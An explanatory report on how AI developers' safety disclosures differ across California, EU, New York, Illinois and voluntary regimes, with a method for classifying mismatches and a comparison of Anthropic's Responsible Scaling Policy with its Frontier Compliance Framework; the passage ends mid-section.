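# What inconsistencies in AI developers' safety disclosures to different regimes reveal

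## What must AI developers disclose about safety, and to whom?

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other developers of the most capable AI models publish their own safety policies and write safety reports required by California and the European Union. Some also answer a questionnaire from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, or describe AI risks in filings to investors. Each set of rules or pledges is a separate disclosure regime. The regimes differ in which models and dangers they cover and who may read the disclosures, and a developer's accounts of the same model do not always match across them.

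Most of what developers disclose appears in two kinds of document. One is the *safety framework*, in which a developer explains in advance how it will look for severe risks from its models and what it will do if it finds them. A typical framework names a few areas of danger, such as help with biological weapons or hacking, and divides each into levels of capability, or *risk tiers*. The developer tests a new model, decides which tier it has reached, and applies the safeguards for that tier. These might be filters on the model's answers or tighter security around its weights, the numbers that make up the model and that a thief could copy and run.

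The framework is a promise about all future models. A *model report* comes later and gives the developer's own account of how it kept that promise for one of them. It describes the tests the developer ran, their results and the safeguards it put in place. Developers usually call the public version a system card or model card, and they send other versions to regulators.

### From company pledges to law

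Safety frameworks began as voluntary policies that each company could rewrite when it liked. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December.

In May 2024, at a government summit in Seoul, leading developers turned the practice into a common pledge, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Signatories promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They also promised to define the level of risk they considered intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below that level. They could withhold commercially sensitive details from the public while sharing more with trusted bodies such as their home governments. No regulator checks whether they keep these promises. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by a Washington think tank,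 counts 20 signatories and ranks the Seoul text among the lightest of the nine frameworks it examines, probably because governments negotiated it with the companies in the weeks before the summit.

Legislators then took up the same document. California's first attempt, the 2024 bill SB 1047, would have gone well beyond industry practice, for instance by requiring developers to be able to shut down their models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The laws that passed afterwards were more modest and resembled what companies already did. CSIS found that state bills, the EU Code, the Seoul pledge and a proposal by Anthropic all included the same four duties: write a safety framework, publish it at least in part, assess the risks of each model, and reduce them.

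GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), first published by the Carnegie Endowment, describes the bargain behind California's law, in which developers design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, and government bodies get the power to check their claims. Developers therefore largely decide what their disclosures contain. According to Gluck's *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act*, neither California's law nor New York's prescribes any particular test. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, adds that California law sets no safety standard that a model must meet before release. Developers that pick their own tiers and tests can also pick different ones for different readers, and most of the mismatches worth studying result from this freedom.

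### What each regime requires in December 2026

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since 1 January 2026. It covers *frontier models*, which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. Most duties apply only to "large" developers, those that with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

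METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, keeps a reference guide to the frontier AI laws, last updated in July 2026. According to the guide, a large developer must publish a safety framework on its website. With each new or substantially changed frontier model, it must also publish a transparency report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it sets, the developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its *internal* use of its models. The public does not see this summary. The developer must also report critical safety incidents to the same office.

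Gluck lists ten topics that the framework must cover, including thresholds for dangerous capability, the security of unreleased weights and the risks of internal use. The developer must review the framework every year, and within 30 days of a material change it must publish the new version and a justification. It may black out passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or national security, but it must then describe what it removed, as far as it can, and keep the full text for five years.

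The state's Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million per violation. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) quotes the penalty clause, under which a large developer is liable if it fails to produce required documents, breaks its own framework, or makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk. A mismatch between two public documents can therefore itself be evidence of a violation, though the Act excuses statements that a developer made reasonably and in good faith.

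California may add further requirements. In September 2026 Newsom ordered state agencies to draft recommendations on compulsory independent verification and wider incident reporting, as Moses recounts. On 18 November the state released its next steps on mandatory standards in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

**The European Union.** The EU AI Act puts its heaviest model duties on general-purpose models "with systemic risk". A model is presumed to fall in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, can exempt a model above the threshold or add one below it. Developers have had to comply with these duties since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2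 August 2026.

The Act gives little detail, so the EU Code of Practice supplies it. A developer that signs the Code's Safety and Security chapter sends the AI Office its safety framework and, before it puts a model on the EU market, a full model report. METR explains that in this report the developer describes the model's architecture and capabilities, documents how it identified and analysed the risks, and justifies its judgement that the remaining risks are acceptable. California asks only for summaries of risk assessments. But the European public may see much less, because a signatory has to publish a summary of the framework or the report only "if and insofar as" this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

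The Commission can fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million, far more than the penalty for a single violation in California. Enforcement has only recently begun, however. The evaluation unit had 36 people just before the powers took effect, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the first formal requests to developers to 24 August 2026. By late November the Commission was also questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

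**New York.** The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It uses California's compute and revenue thresholds and its definition of catastrophic risk, but applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. It also requires much the same documents. METR reads the law as requiring a more detailed framework than California's. Gluck finds that the lists of topics are identical and that the main difference is one verb, since developers must describe how they "approach" each topic in California and how they "handle" it in New York. If Gluck is right, one framework could satisfy both states, and any difference between a developer's two versions would come from the developer, not the laws.

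New York also requires large developers to register and to name their main owners. The state opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). The law exempts incident reports from public records requests. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The Attorney General, who brings the cases, announced an AI unit on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

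**Illinois's SB 315**, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, also begins on 1 January 2027. It follows California's definitions, and METR describes its penalties as similar. Its framework requirement starts on 1 January 2028, along with an annual independent audit that neither California nor New York requires.

A federal law could still override all three state laws. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, described a draft in September that would do so, and a December 2025 presidential order had already set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

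**International and federal pledges.** The G7 governments began the Hiroshima Process in 2023 and agreed a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. Since 2025 the OECD has run a voluntary reporting scheme under the process, in which companies answer standard questions about how they manage risk and the OECD posts the answers online. The scheme has no compute threshold, no numerical definition of severe risk and no fines.

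*AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a newer pledge, the White House accord of 29 September 2026. They have since agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

| Regime | Document | When due | Who outside the company sees it | Who enforces, and highest fine |
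|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary policies, Seoul commitments | Safety framework | February 2025 for Seoul signatories | Public | Nobody; no fine |
| California, SB 53 | Safety framework | Since January 2026; yearly review | Public, except redacted passages, which stay in the company's files | Attorney General; $1 million per violation |
| California, SB 53 | Transparency report | At or before a model's release | Public, with the same exception | As above |
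| California, SB 53 | Summary of risk from internal use | Every three months | Regulator only (Office of Emergency Services) | As above |
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident report | Within 15 days; 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | Regulator; the state produces an anonymised yearly report | As above |
| EU Code, Safety and Security chapter | Safety framework | Duty since August 2025 | Regulator (AI Office); public summary only where necessary | Commission; 3% of turnover or €15 million |
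| EU Code, Safety and Security chapter | Full model report | Before a model enters the EU market | Regulator; public summary only where necessary | As above |
| EU Code, Safety and Security chapter | Serious incident report | Within 2 to 15 days, by type of harm | Regulator | As above |
| New York, RAISE | Safety framework, transparency report | From January 2027 | Public, with redactions | Attorney General; $1 million, then $3 million |
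| New York, RAISE | Incident reports, summaries of risk from internal use | From January 2027; incidents within 72 hours | Regulator (Department of Financial Services) | As above |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Transparency report; from 2028 also framework and audit report | From January 2027 | Public, with redactions; the full audit report stays with the company unless the state asks for it | State authorities; similar to California |
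| Hiroshima Process | Answers to the OECD's questions | Voluntary | Public | Nobody; no fine |

### What counts as a severe risk

Under SB 53, a *catastrophic risk* is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must also come about in one of three ways: the model gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; with no meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or it escapes the control of its developer or user.

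Gluck notes that the Act also excludes risks from information that anyone could find publicly in much the same form, and risks from lawful activity by the federal government. The Act does not count a fall in share prices as property damage.

The EU AI Act sets no casualty threshold for *systemic risk*. It defines the term as a risk that stems from the most advanced capabilities of general-purpose models, can spread at scale, and has a significant impact on the EU market because of the models' reach or their effects on health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Code names four risks that every signatory must assess: loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

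The two lists look similar but treat some cases differently. Suppose a model helps a criminal gang write software that shuts down a hospital network. The EU's list covers this under cyber offence. California's cyberattack clause covers only attacks that a model conducts without meaningful human oversight, so it excludes help to a human gang, regardless of how many patients die. If a model is very good at persuading voters of falsehoods, an EU signatory has to assess that ability, while SB 53 has no category for it. Both regimes cover a model that can guide a novice through making a nerve agent, though California's does so only if the assessor thinks an attack could harm more than 50 people.

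A developer can give the EU a long account of manipulation tests, leave them out of its Californian transparency report, and comply with both sets of rules. The compute thresholds also differ, so a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations presumptively needs a European model report but not a Californian one. CSIS concludes that the EU covers more models, more risks and more kinds of harm than any current state law. California goes further on internal use, which is the subject of its quarterly summaries, whereas the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before it markets them.

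### Who signed the EU Code

Signing the code is voluntary. The large developers split three ways in the summer of 2025, and the signatory list in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) still showed that split in September 2026. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed all three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

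Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, as *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (Reuters, 2025) reported it would, so it has made the same commitments on severe risks as the full signatories. Meta signed nothing. It had said that the Code set Europe "down the wrong path", TechInformed reported. The first list of signatories included no Chinese companies, and Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot were still absent in 2026. The Commission set no deadline for signing, so any of these companies could join later.

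A company that refuses to sign the Code must still comply with the Act, so Meta has to show by other adequate means that it does. Kodama and Chen quote Commission guidelines under which such a company might, for example, submit a "gap analysis" that compares its own measures with those in an approved code, and should expect more requests for information and for access to its models. For signatories, the European Commission says that it will concentrate on whether they adhere to the Code, and Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that they could also expect smaller fines. Meta's European paperwork may therefore be structured differently from other developers'. If it lacks a section that Anthropic's or OpenAI's model report contains, that alone is poor evidence of weaker safety work.

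### Which documents an outsider can compare

A reader without special access can compare a developer's voluntary policy with the framework it publishes for California and look for promises that appear in only one of them. They can also check the Californian framework against the transparency report for a particular model to see whether the developer ran the assessments it had promised. The OECD answers and investor filings are also public and can be compared with these documents. New York's frameworks will be available from 2027 and Illinois's from 2028.

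SB 53 lets a developer put its transparency report inside a larger document such as a system card. The report and the system card may therefore be the same text, in which case agreement between them is not evidence that the developer's disclosures are consistent.

The most informative comparison would be between the public system card and the full EU model report. The developer writes both about the same model at nearly the same time, and the EU report must explain why the risks are acceptable. Outsiders can see only whatever summary of the EU report the developer publishes. If a system card omits a test, a reader cannot find out whether the developer told the AI Office about it.

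The summaries of internal risk that developers file with California are also not public. They matter because a developer may use a model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it. Incident reports are nearly as hard to check, because outsiders can read a company's blog post about an accident but not the report it filed, and California's yearly digest of such reports is anonymised.

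Regulators see more than the public, but each mainly sees the reports it receives. The AI Office receives the European reports and the Office of Emergency Services receives the Californian ones, and neither automatically gets the other's. State law lets California share incident reports with other government bodies, and lets New York share both incident reports and internal-risk summaries. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes using an existing platform for financial regulators as a secure channel between the states. For now, only the developer has every version of its disclosures and the test records behind them.

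## How can a real contradiction be told from a difference of format?

Two documents about the same model may differ because the developer was careless or hid something, or because two regimes asked for different things. To find out which, a reader has to check that the two statements describe the same thing, then work out what kind of difference remains.

### Aligning two statements

It is easier to compare single statements than whole documents. Take the statement "the model did not reach the high tier for biological risk". Before setting it against a statement from another document, the reader should match six things:

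1. The legal entity. A parent company in California may train a model that its Irish subsidiary sells in Europe.
2. The model version. Developers keep adjusting a model after release, sometimes under the same name, and its test scores move.
3. The date. Frameworks change as well as models, so a rating has to go with the version of the framework in force at the time.
4. The risk category. "Cyber risk" in a European report includes help to human hackers, which California's definition mostly leaves out.
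5. The threshold. "Below the threshold" means little until the reader knows where the developer put it.
6. The safeguards in place. A model gives more dangerous answers with its filters off, and developers test it both ways.

Thresholds take the most care to compare. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024, updated December 2025) collects the definitions of twelve developers, and three of them use different terms for roughly the same person. OpenAI's High tier for biology and chemistry is about help to "novices", whom OpenAI defines as anyone with a basic relevant technical background. Microsoft's High tier includes help to "medium-skilled" actors, and Anthropic's nearest level concerns people with "basic technical backgrounds". Microsoft and Anthropic both give a science or engineering education as their example.

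Other differences in the definitions matter more. OpenAI measures a model's help against the tools available in 2021, while Google DeepMind uses a baseline without generative AI. Anthropic's level covers radiological and nuclear weapons, and OpenAI's tier does not. A model could therefore cross one company's threshold and stay below another's.

The same thing can happen within one company if it writes one set of tiers for a law and another for its own policy. The rules allow this, since the EU Code requires measurable tiers for each risk, including at least one that the model has not reached, whereas SB 53 requires thresholds but lets the developer choose whether to have several. A company's tiers can also change over time. OpenAI rated its 2024 model o1-preview "medium" for biological risk, but the version of its Preparedness Framework that was current at the time of METR's update had only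 High and Critical tiers, so the old rating has no counterpart in it.

### Five kinds of gap

Some mismatches disappear once the statements line up. The rest belong to one of five classes.

A *scope difference* arises because two regimes ask for disclosures about different models, risks or dates, or for different readers. For example, a developer might describe its manipulation tests only to the EU.

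A *difference of detail or redaction* means both documents cover the same item, but the developer wrote less about it or blacked out part of it in one of them.

A *lag in updating* occurs when the developer has changed one document but not yet the other. Some updates have a deadline, such as SB 53's 30 days for a changed framework, and missing it may be a violation.

An *omission* is something missing from a document that the developer said, there or elsewhere, it would report. Without such a promise, a test may be missing only because the regime doesn't cover it.

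A *contradiction* is a pair of statements about the same model, date and risk that cannot both be true.

Trying the classes in this order makes sense because the innocent explanations are usually the quickest to check. But the order doesn't show how much a developer is to blame, since a developer can use a redaction to hide a failed test, and a typing error can cause a contradiction.

### A worked example

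Norrowdale AI and its model, Larch 2, are invented. Norrowdale published a framework for California in January 2026. It released Larch 2 on 3 March with a Californian transparency report, and on 20 April it posted a summary of the model report it had sent to the EU AI Office. A reader who compares the three documents finds eight apparent mismatches.

| Californian documents | European summary | What the reader finds on checking | Class |
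|---|---|---|---|
| Norrowdale Inc. describes how it guards the model's weights | Norrowdale Ireland writes that it holds no weights | Two legal entities | No gap |
| Larch 2 solves 31% of a set of hacking tasks | Larch solves 44% of the same tasks | The 44% is for an April update, Larch 2.1 | No gap |
| Larch 2 gives usable answers to 3% of dangerous chemistry questions | It gives usable answers to 38% | Filters on in California's figure, off in Europe's | No gap |
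| No manipulation tests | A long account of manipulation tests | SB 53 has no such category | Scope difference |
| An outside tester, name blacked out | The same tester, named | One test, described twice | Detail or redaction |
| Two tiers for cyber risk | Three tiers for cyber risk | Norrowdale changed its tiers on 10 April and has until 10 May to publish the change in California | Lag |
| The framework promises a loss-of-control assessment of every new model, but the transparency report has none | None | No rule or redaction explains it | Omission |
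| Larch 2 was below the High tier for biological risk at release | Larch 2 had reached the High tier before release | Same entity, version, date, tier and safeguards | Contradiction |

Only the last two of the eight mismatches call for an explanation from the company now, and the lag will call for one too if it lasts beyond 10 May.

Even those two leave questions unanswered. Norrowdale may have skipped the loss-of-control assessment, or it may have run the assessment and failed to write it up. One of the two statements about the biological tier must be false, but the documents do not show which. An employee may have pasted the rating for Larch 2.1 into the European summary by mistake, or Norrowdale may have misled the public in California. Which of these happened matters legally because of SB 53's good-faith exception, and settling it would require the original test records.

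### How much does a gap prove?

A gap is evidence of weak safety practice to the extent that it is more common among developers with weak practice than among those with sound practice. The *likelihood ratio* measures this as the share of developers with weak practice that have the gap, divided by the share of developers with sound practice that have it.

Suppose that 20 of 100 developers have weak practice, and that a promised assessment is missing for 60% of the weak developers and 10% of the sound ones. Then 12 weak developers and 8 sound ones have a missing assessment. A developer picked at random from those 20 has a 60% chance of having weak practice, compared with 20% for one picked from all 100.

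The same sum in terms of odds is:

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. The likelihood ratio is 60% ÷ 10% = 6. The posterior odds are 0.25 × 6 = 1.5, or 3 to 2, which is a probability of 60%.

If a difference in wording appears in the disclosures of 90% of developers with weak practice and 80% of those with sound practice, 82 of 100 developers will have it, and 18 of those 82 will have weak practice. Finding the difference therefore raises the probability of weak practice only from 20% to about 22%, because most developers have it either way.

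All these numbers are illustrative, not estimates for real AI developers. The result depends heavily on how often sound developers have the gap. If hurried but competent companies left out promised assessments in 40% of cases instead of 10%, the same omission would raise the chance of weak practice to about 27%, not 60%. Alignment comes first because discarding mismatches that come from different versions or definitions removes many of the gaps that sound developers have, which makes the remaining gaps stronger evidence of weak practice.

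With the original numbers, two missing assessments would raise the probability to 90%, but only if they went missing independently. If one delayed round of testing caused both, the second omission adds very little to the probability.

Agreement between disclosures can also be evidence of sound practice. In the first example, when the promised assessment does appear, the probability that the developer's practice is weak falls from 20% to 10%. But agreement is evidence only if weak developers find it harder to produce, and copying makes it easy for everyone. If developers paste the same paragraph into both documents, the text might match in 95% of weak cases and 95% of sound ones. The likelihood ratio is then 1, and the probability stays at 20%. If two teams instead write their accounts separately from the test records, the accounts might match in 45% of weak cases and 90% of sound ones. A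 match would then lower the probability to about 11%.

A Californian transparency report that is part of a system card is an extreme case of copying, and any error in one is also in the other. Small differences in rounding or order can be reassuring, because they suggest that two people went back to the data. Copied wording may also hide a difference between two claims, as it would if Norrowdale wrote in both documents that Larch was "below the cyber threshold" but used a higher threshold in one of them.

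### Profit in Germany, loss in America

Companies published parallel accounts of their finances long before they published AI safety reports. In 1993 Daimler-Benz, the maker of Mercedes cars, became the first German company to list its shares on the New York Stock Exchange. The chairman of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the American stock market, had announced that March that the terms required the company to publish figures under American accounting rules together with its usual German reports (Breeden, 1993, *The Listing of Shares of Daimler-Benz in the U.S. Securities Market*).

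Daimler-Benz reported a net profit of DM 615 million for 1993 under German accounting rules and a loss of DM 1.8 billion under American ones, according to its annual report for that year, *Positioning for the future*. Both figures covered the same companies over the same twelve months.

The difference came from the accounting rules. German law allowed companies to set aside much larger provisions against possible losses than American rules did. The two systems also treated pensions, deferred taxes and the cost of acquired businesses differently. When Daimler-Benz moved its German accounts closer to American practice in 1993, that change alone added a one-time pre-tax gain of DM 2.6 billion to them.

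So the two results did not contradict each other, but a reader who dismissed the gap as a matter of format would have missed how badly the business had done. By its own measure, the company made an operating loss of DM 3.3 billion, and it acknowledged that only lower taxes and accounting changes had kept the German figure positive. Even when a difference in scope is legitimate, readers can learn something from it that they would not learn from one document alone.

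In 1992, the profit had been about DM 1.4 billion under either set of rules. The rules differed then too, but the differences happened to nearly cancel out in that year's total.

Readers could follow all this because Daimler-Benz published a reconciliation, a table that adjusts the German result item by item until it reaches the American one. The AI regimes require no comparable reconciliation, even from a developer that uses one set of risk tiers in its own policy and another in its legal framework.

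### Climate reports and financial filings

Climate reporting is closer to the AI case, because companies describe the same risks in voluntary reports and in documents that auditors or regulators check. Müller, Ormazabal and colleagues (2024), in *Climate disclosure in financial statements*, studied reporting from 2018 to 2023 by companies in the STOXX Europe 600, an index of large European firms. They searched the companies' audited financial statements and other reporting for climate terms, and used a language model to find paragraphs about climate in both.

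The average number of climate terms in the audited statements rose from 4 to 21, but companies still wrote roughly ten times as much about climate elsewhere. The audited passages tracked a company's actual exposure to climate risk more closely than its other reports, where even companies with little exposure wrote at length. Companies that disclosed more under audit also made fewer vague climate promises outside it, although the audit may not be the cause.

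Investors and campaigners had complained that the financial statements left out too much. The same researchers then traced individual climate topics from the voluntary reports into the audited statements and found many missing. *Why the financial statements are not supposed to say everything about climate*, their article for the European Corporate Governance Institute, explains that much of the gap had a legitimate reason. Some topics had no monetary value, some concerned only future plans, and others did not meet the accounting rules for inclusion. The researchers suggest applying the same reasoning to disclosures about AI risk. Their result is a good argument for alignment, but it does not account for the whole gap.

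A difference in scope is a weaker excuse for a discrepancy when a company reports the same quantity twice. Depoers, Jeanjean and Jerome (2016) found in *Voluntary Disclosure of Greenhouse Gas Emissions* that French listed companies gave significantly lower emissions figures in their own corporate reports than to the Carbon Disclosure Project (CDP), which collects environmental data for investors. Where the two figures differed, the companies explained their method more fully in the corporate report. Depoers and colleagues think they did so to make the numbers more credible. The explanations at least let readers check the gap.

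Many such conflicts are probably mistakes. Clarity AI, a sustainability data vendor, examined 859 companies that reported to CDP in 2022 and found that one in five had given CDP emissions figures that differed from those in their own reports (*1 in 5 companies have disparities between CDP GHG emissions reporting*). It attributes about 80% of the differences to human error in filling in CDP's questionnaire. Clarity AI has a commercial interest in showing that raw data need checking, so its figures deserve some caution. But if AI developers make clerical errors at anything like this rate, a single conflicting number is weak evidence of bad safety practice, even when it is a true contradiction.

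Regulators have also compared such documents. In its first comment, the SEC's *Sample Letter to Companies Regarding Climate Change Disclosures* (2021) notes that the company disclosed more in its social responsibility report than in its SEC filings, and asks whether it had considered including the same kind of information in both. Six of the nine companies in one round of climate letters received this question, according to Audit Analytics' *The SEC focuses on climate change in latest round of comment letters*.

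This approach seems sensible for most gaps between AI disclosures too, since the regulator asks for a reason before deciding that anything is wrong. The SEC also reminded companies that they must add any material information needed to keep their required statements from being misleading. A long voluntary report can therefore help show that a short legal filing left out too much.

### What existing scores of AI frameworks measure

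Most published comparisons of AI safety frameworks measure companies against each other or against a checklist, and do not test whether one company's documents agree with each other. The most detailed is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at SaferAI, a group that works on AI risk management. It scored the frameworks of twelve developers that had made the Seoul commitments.

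The assessment used 65 weighted criteria, adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, in four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governing the whole process. For each criterion, a framework could score anything from 0%, if the developer did not mention the subject, to 100%. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider". One researcher scored three of the areas and a second scored governance. Two more then checked all 780 scores for consistency.

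Overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. OpenAI scored 33%, G42 24%, Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. A company that matched the best provision any of the twelve had adopted on each criterion would have scored 54%, so higher scores were possible with existing practices. The researchers acknowledge that the low scores partly reflect a demanding standard, because AI risk management is far younger than nuclear safety. SaferAI disclosed that it had helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company, which came third.

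For Anthropic, Stelling and colleagues scored version 2.2 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025. They left out the Frontier Compliance Framework, which Anthropic published that December, because they judged the older policy more comprehensive. Their scores also do not reflect the third version of the policy, released in February 2026. Scoring only the more comprehensive framework is reasonable for ranking companies, but it means that a company could promise very different things in two frameworks without any effect on its score.

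Ratings of the same company can differ because they cover different things. Meta scored slightly higher than Google DeepMind in Stelling and colleagues' study, whereas AI Lab Watch, another rating project, gave DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Stelling and colleagues attribute the disagreement to having scored only the promises in the frameworks, while other raters also considered safety research and model cards.

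The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, took an approach closer to alignment. It listed measures from the EU Code's Safety and Security chapter and, beside each one, summarised what eight companies had published about it, without scoring them. The topics include decision-making, audit, oversight, risk culture, transparency, safeguards and monitoring. For example, the Code calls for someone to provide assurance on how a company manages risk. The institute noted that OpenAI requires independent security audits for its High tier, and it found no mention of audit functions in Meta's or xAI's framework.

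The mapping gives each comparison a common question, but some entries need aligning. Google DeepMind's column is labelled as version 3.0 of its framework, while several of the governance entries come from version 2.0. The entries on safeguards mix promises from frameworks with facts from system cards, such as the protections that Anthropic applied to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The institute compared the Code with the companies' voluntary policies, not with the frameworks that signatories send to the AI Office. An item missing from the mapping therefore does not establish that the company broke the Code, but it is a reason to check the framework the company sent to the AI Office.

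Reading a document also requires judgement. The Future of Life Institute found no audit function in xAI's framework, but Stelling and colleagues gave xAI 10% on internal audit because it promised to review its own adherence regularly.

More fundamentally, these methods measure what developers write rather than what they do. A developer with careful practices and a short framework can score below one with worse practices and a longer framework. The Future of Life Institute found no public safety framework from Z.ai, a Chinese developer, yet it also recorded that Z.ai has a written policy of notifying a regulator if a model exceeds its "unacceptable-risk" threshold. A framework can also make a developer look more careful than it is. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card after committing in its framework to share evaluation results.

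A high score also doesn't mean that the promised process is any good. A company can earn credit for defining a capability threshold even if it sets the threshold so high that a dangerous model falls below it, or for hiring outside auditors even if they lack the expertise or independence to find much. Someone would have to examine the company's internal records and check whether its safeguards work to discover either problem.

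## How does Anthropic's legal framework differ from its own safety policy?

Anthropic publishes two safety frameworks. Its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) is voluntary and dates from September 2023. It published its legal framework, the Frontier Compliance Framework (FCF), on 19 December 2025, thirteen days before California's SB 53 took effect. California can fine Anthropic for breaking a promise in the FCF, whereas no regulator enforces the RSP.

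Anthropic has revised both documents since the FCF first appeared. Version 2.2 of the RSP, from May 2025, was in force at the time. On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced it with version 3.0, a complete rewrite, which it has amended four times. The latest version in METR's index, *Published company policies*, is 3.4, which took effect on 8 July. The FCF has had four versions, the latest dated 24 July.

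### Why Anthropic keeps two documents

When Anthropic announced the FCF, it said the document would serve "SB 53 and other regulatory requirements", while the RSP would continue to describe what the company considers best practice, even where that goes beyond the law or differs from it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) adds that the company wants the policy to focus on the catastrophic risks it prioritises most rather than expand to cover every legal duty.

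The two documents also define catastrophe differently. In the RSP, Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" for the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence or to the stability of global systems, and explicitly sets statutory definitions aside. SB 53's threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries is much lower. A chemical attack that killed 200 people could therefore be a catastrophe under California law but perhaps not under the RSP.

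This explains many of the differences in scope. But the arrangement also lets Anthropic choose which of its promises the state can enforce. A commitment in the RSP has little legal force unless it is also in the FCF, although SB 53's ban on materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk applies to both documents.

The "other regulatory requirements" evidently include Europe's. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how developers revise their frameworks, reprints the FCF's changelog. There, Anthropic uses two terms from the EU rules, "systemic risk categories" and "Harmful Manipulation".

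| | RSP 2.2 (May 2025) | RSP 3.4 (July 2026) | FCF (since December 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; automated AI research; cyber operations, under investigation | Chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by AI; automated research | Cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; sabotage and loss of control; manipulation, with tiers since March 2026 |
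| Thresholds | Two for weapons, two for AI research | Two for weapons, one for sabotage, one for automated research | Numbered tiers |
| Safeguards | A required set for each threshold | The company's own plan, beside stricter recommendations for the whole industry | An "approach to mitigations"; critics dispute whether the tiers require any |
| Pause | Stop training if the required security is not ready | Delay only in certain competitive situations | Anthropic's announcement mentions none |
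| Security | A fixed standard, with audits | At least the current protections | Protection of model weights, with audits |
| Internal models | Access controls and monitoring | Public analysis of the riskiest | SB 53 requires the framework to cover internal use |
| Outside review | Expert input on assessments | Review of some risk reports; yearly check of procedures | SB 53 requires an account of how the company uses outside assessors |

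### Nuclear weapons and cyberattacks

Version 2.2 of the RSP covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It treated cyber operations more loosely, listing them among capabilities that might need stronger safeguards once Anthropic understood them better. In version 3.0, Anthropic narrowed the weapons thresholds to chemical and biological weapons and set no threshold for cyber operations. It also dropped the commitment to keep the list, and Zhu could not find that change in Anthropic's announcement of the new version. The FCF, by contrast, has covered radiological and nuclear weapons and cyber offence from the beginning.

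Legal requirements explain most of this difference. SB 53 and the EU Code both name these dangers, so a legal framework has to address them, while a voluntary policy doesn't. Anthropic doesn't claim in either document that the risks missing from its policy are small. By the method set out above, this is a difference in scope.

Anthropic's stated priorities explain the RSP's omission of nuclear and radiological weapons better than its lack of a cyber threshold. In June 2026, Anthropic proposed that governments prioritise biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control and automated research. That list also omits nuclear and radiological weapons, but it includes cyber operations, for which the RSP had no threshold. Anthropic may consider the FCF the right place to address cyber operations, or think that few cyberattacks would be catastrophic in the RSP's sense. Only the FCF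 sets out tiers for hacking, so on this subject the legal framework goes further than the voluntary policy, contrary to the usual expectation.

The two documents also differ in scope on manipulation, because the FCF has to satisfy the EU Code and the RSP does not. It is harder to explain why Anthropic did not introduce its first manipulation tiers, which it called "nascent", until 2 March 2026, when its duties under the EU AI Act had begun in August 2025. Unless it had given the AI Office such tiers in another document, it lagged by about seven months, during which the Commission could not yet fine anyone.

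### How a voluntary threshold becomes a legal one

Anthropic tends to change thresholds in the RSP first and in the FCF later. The clearest example is the threshold for AI that automates AI research. This threshold is important because such a system could bring on all the other dangers faster.

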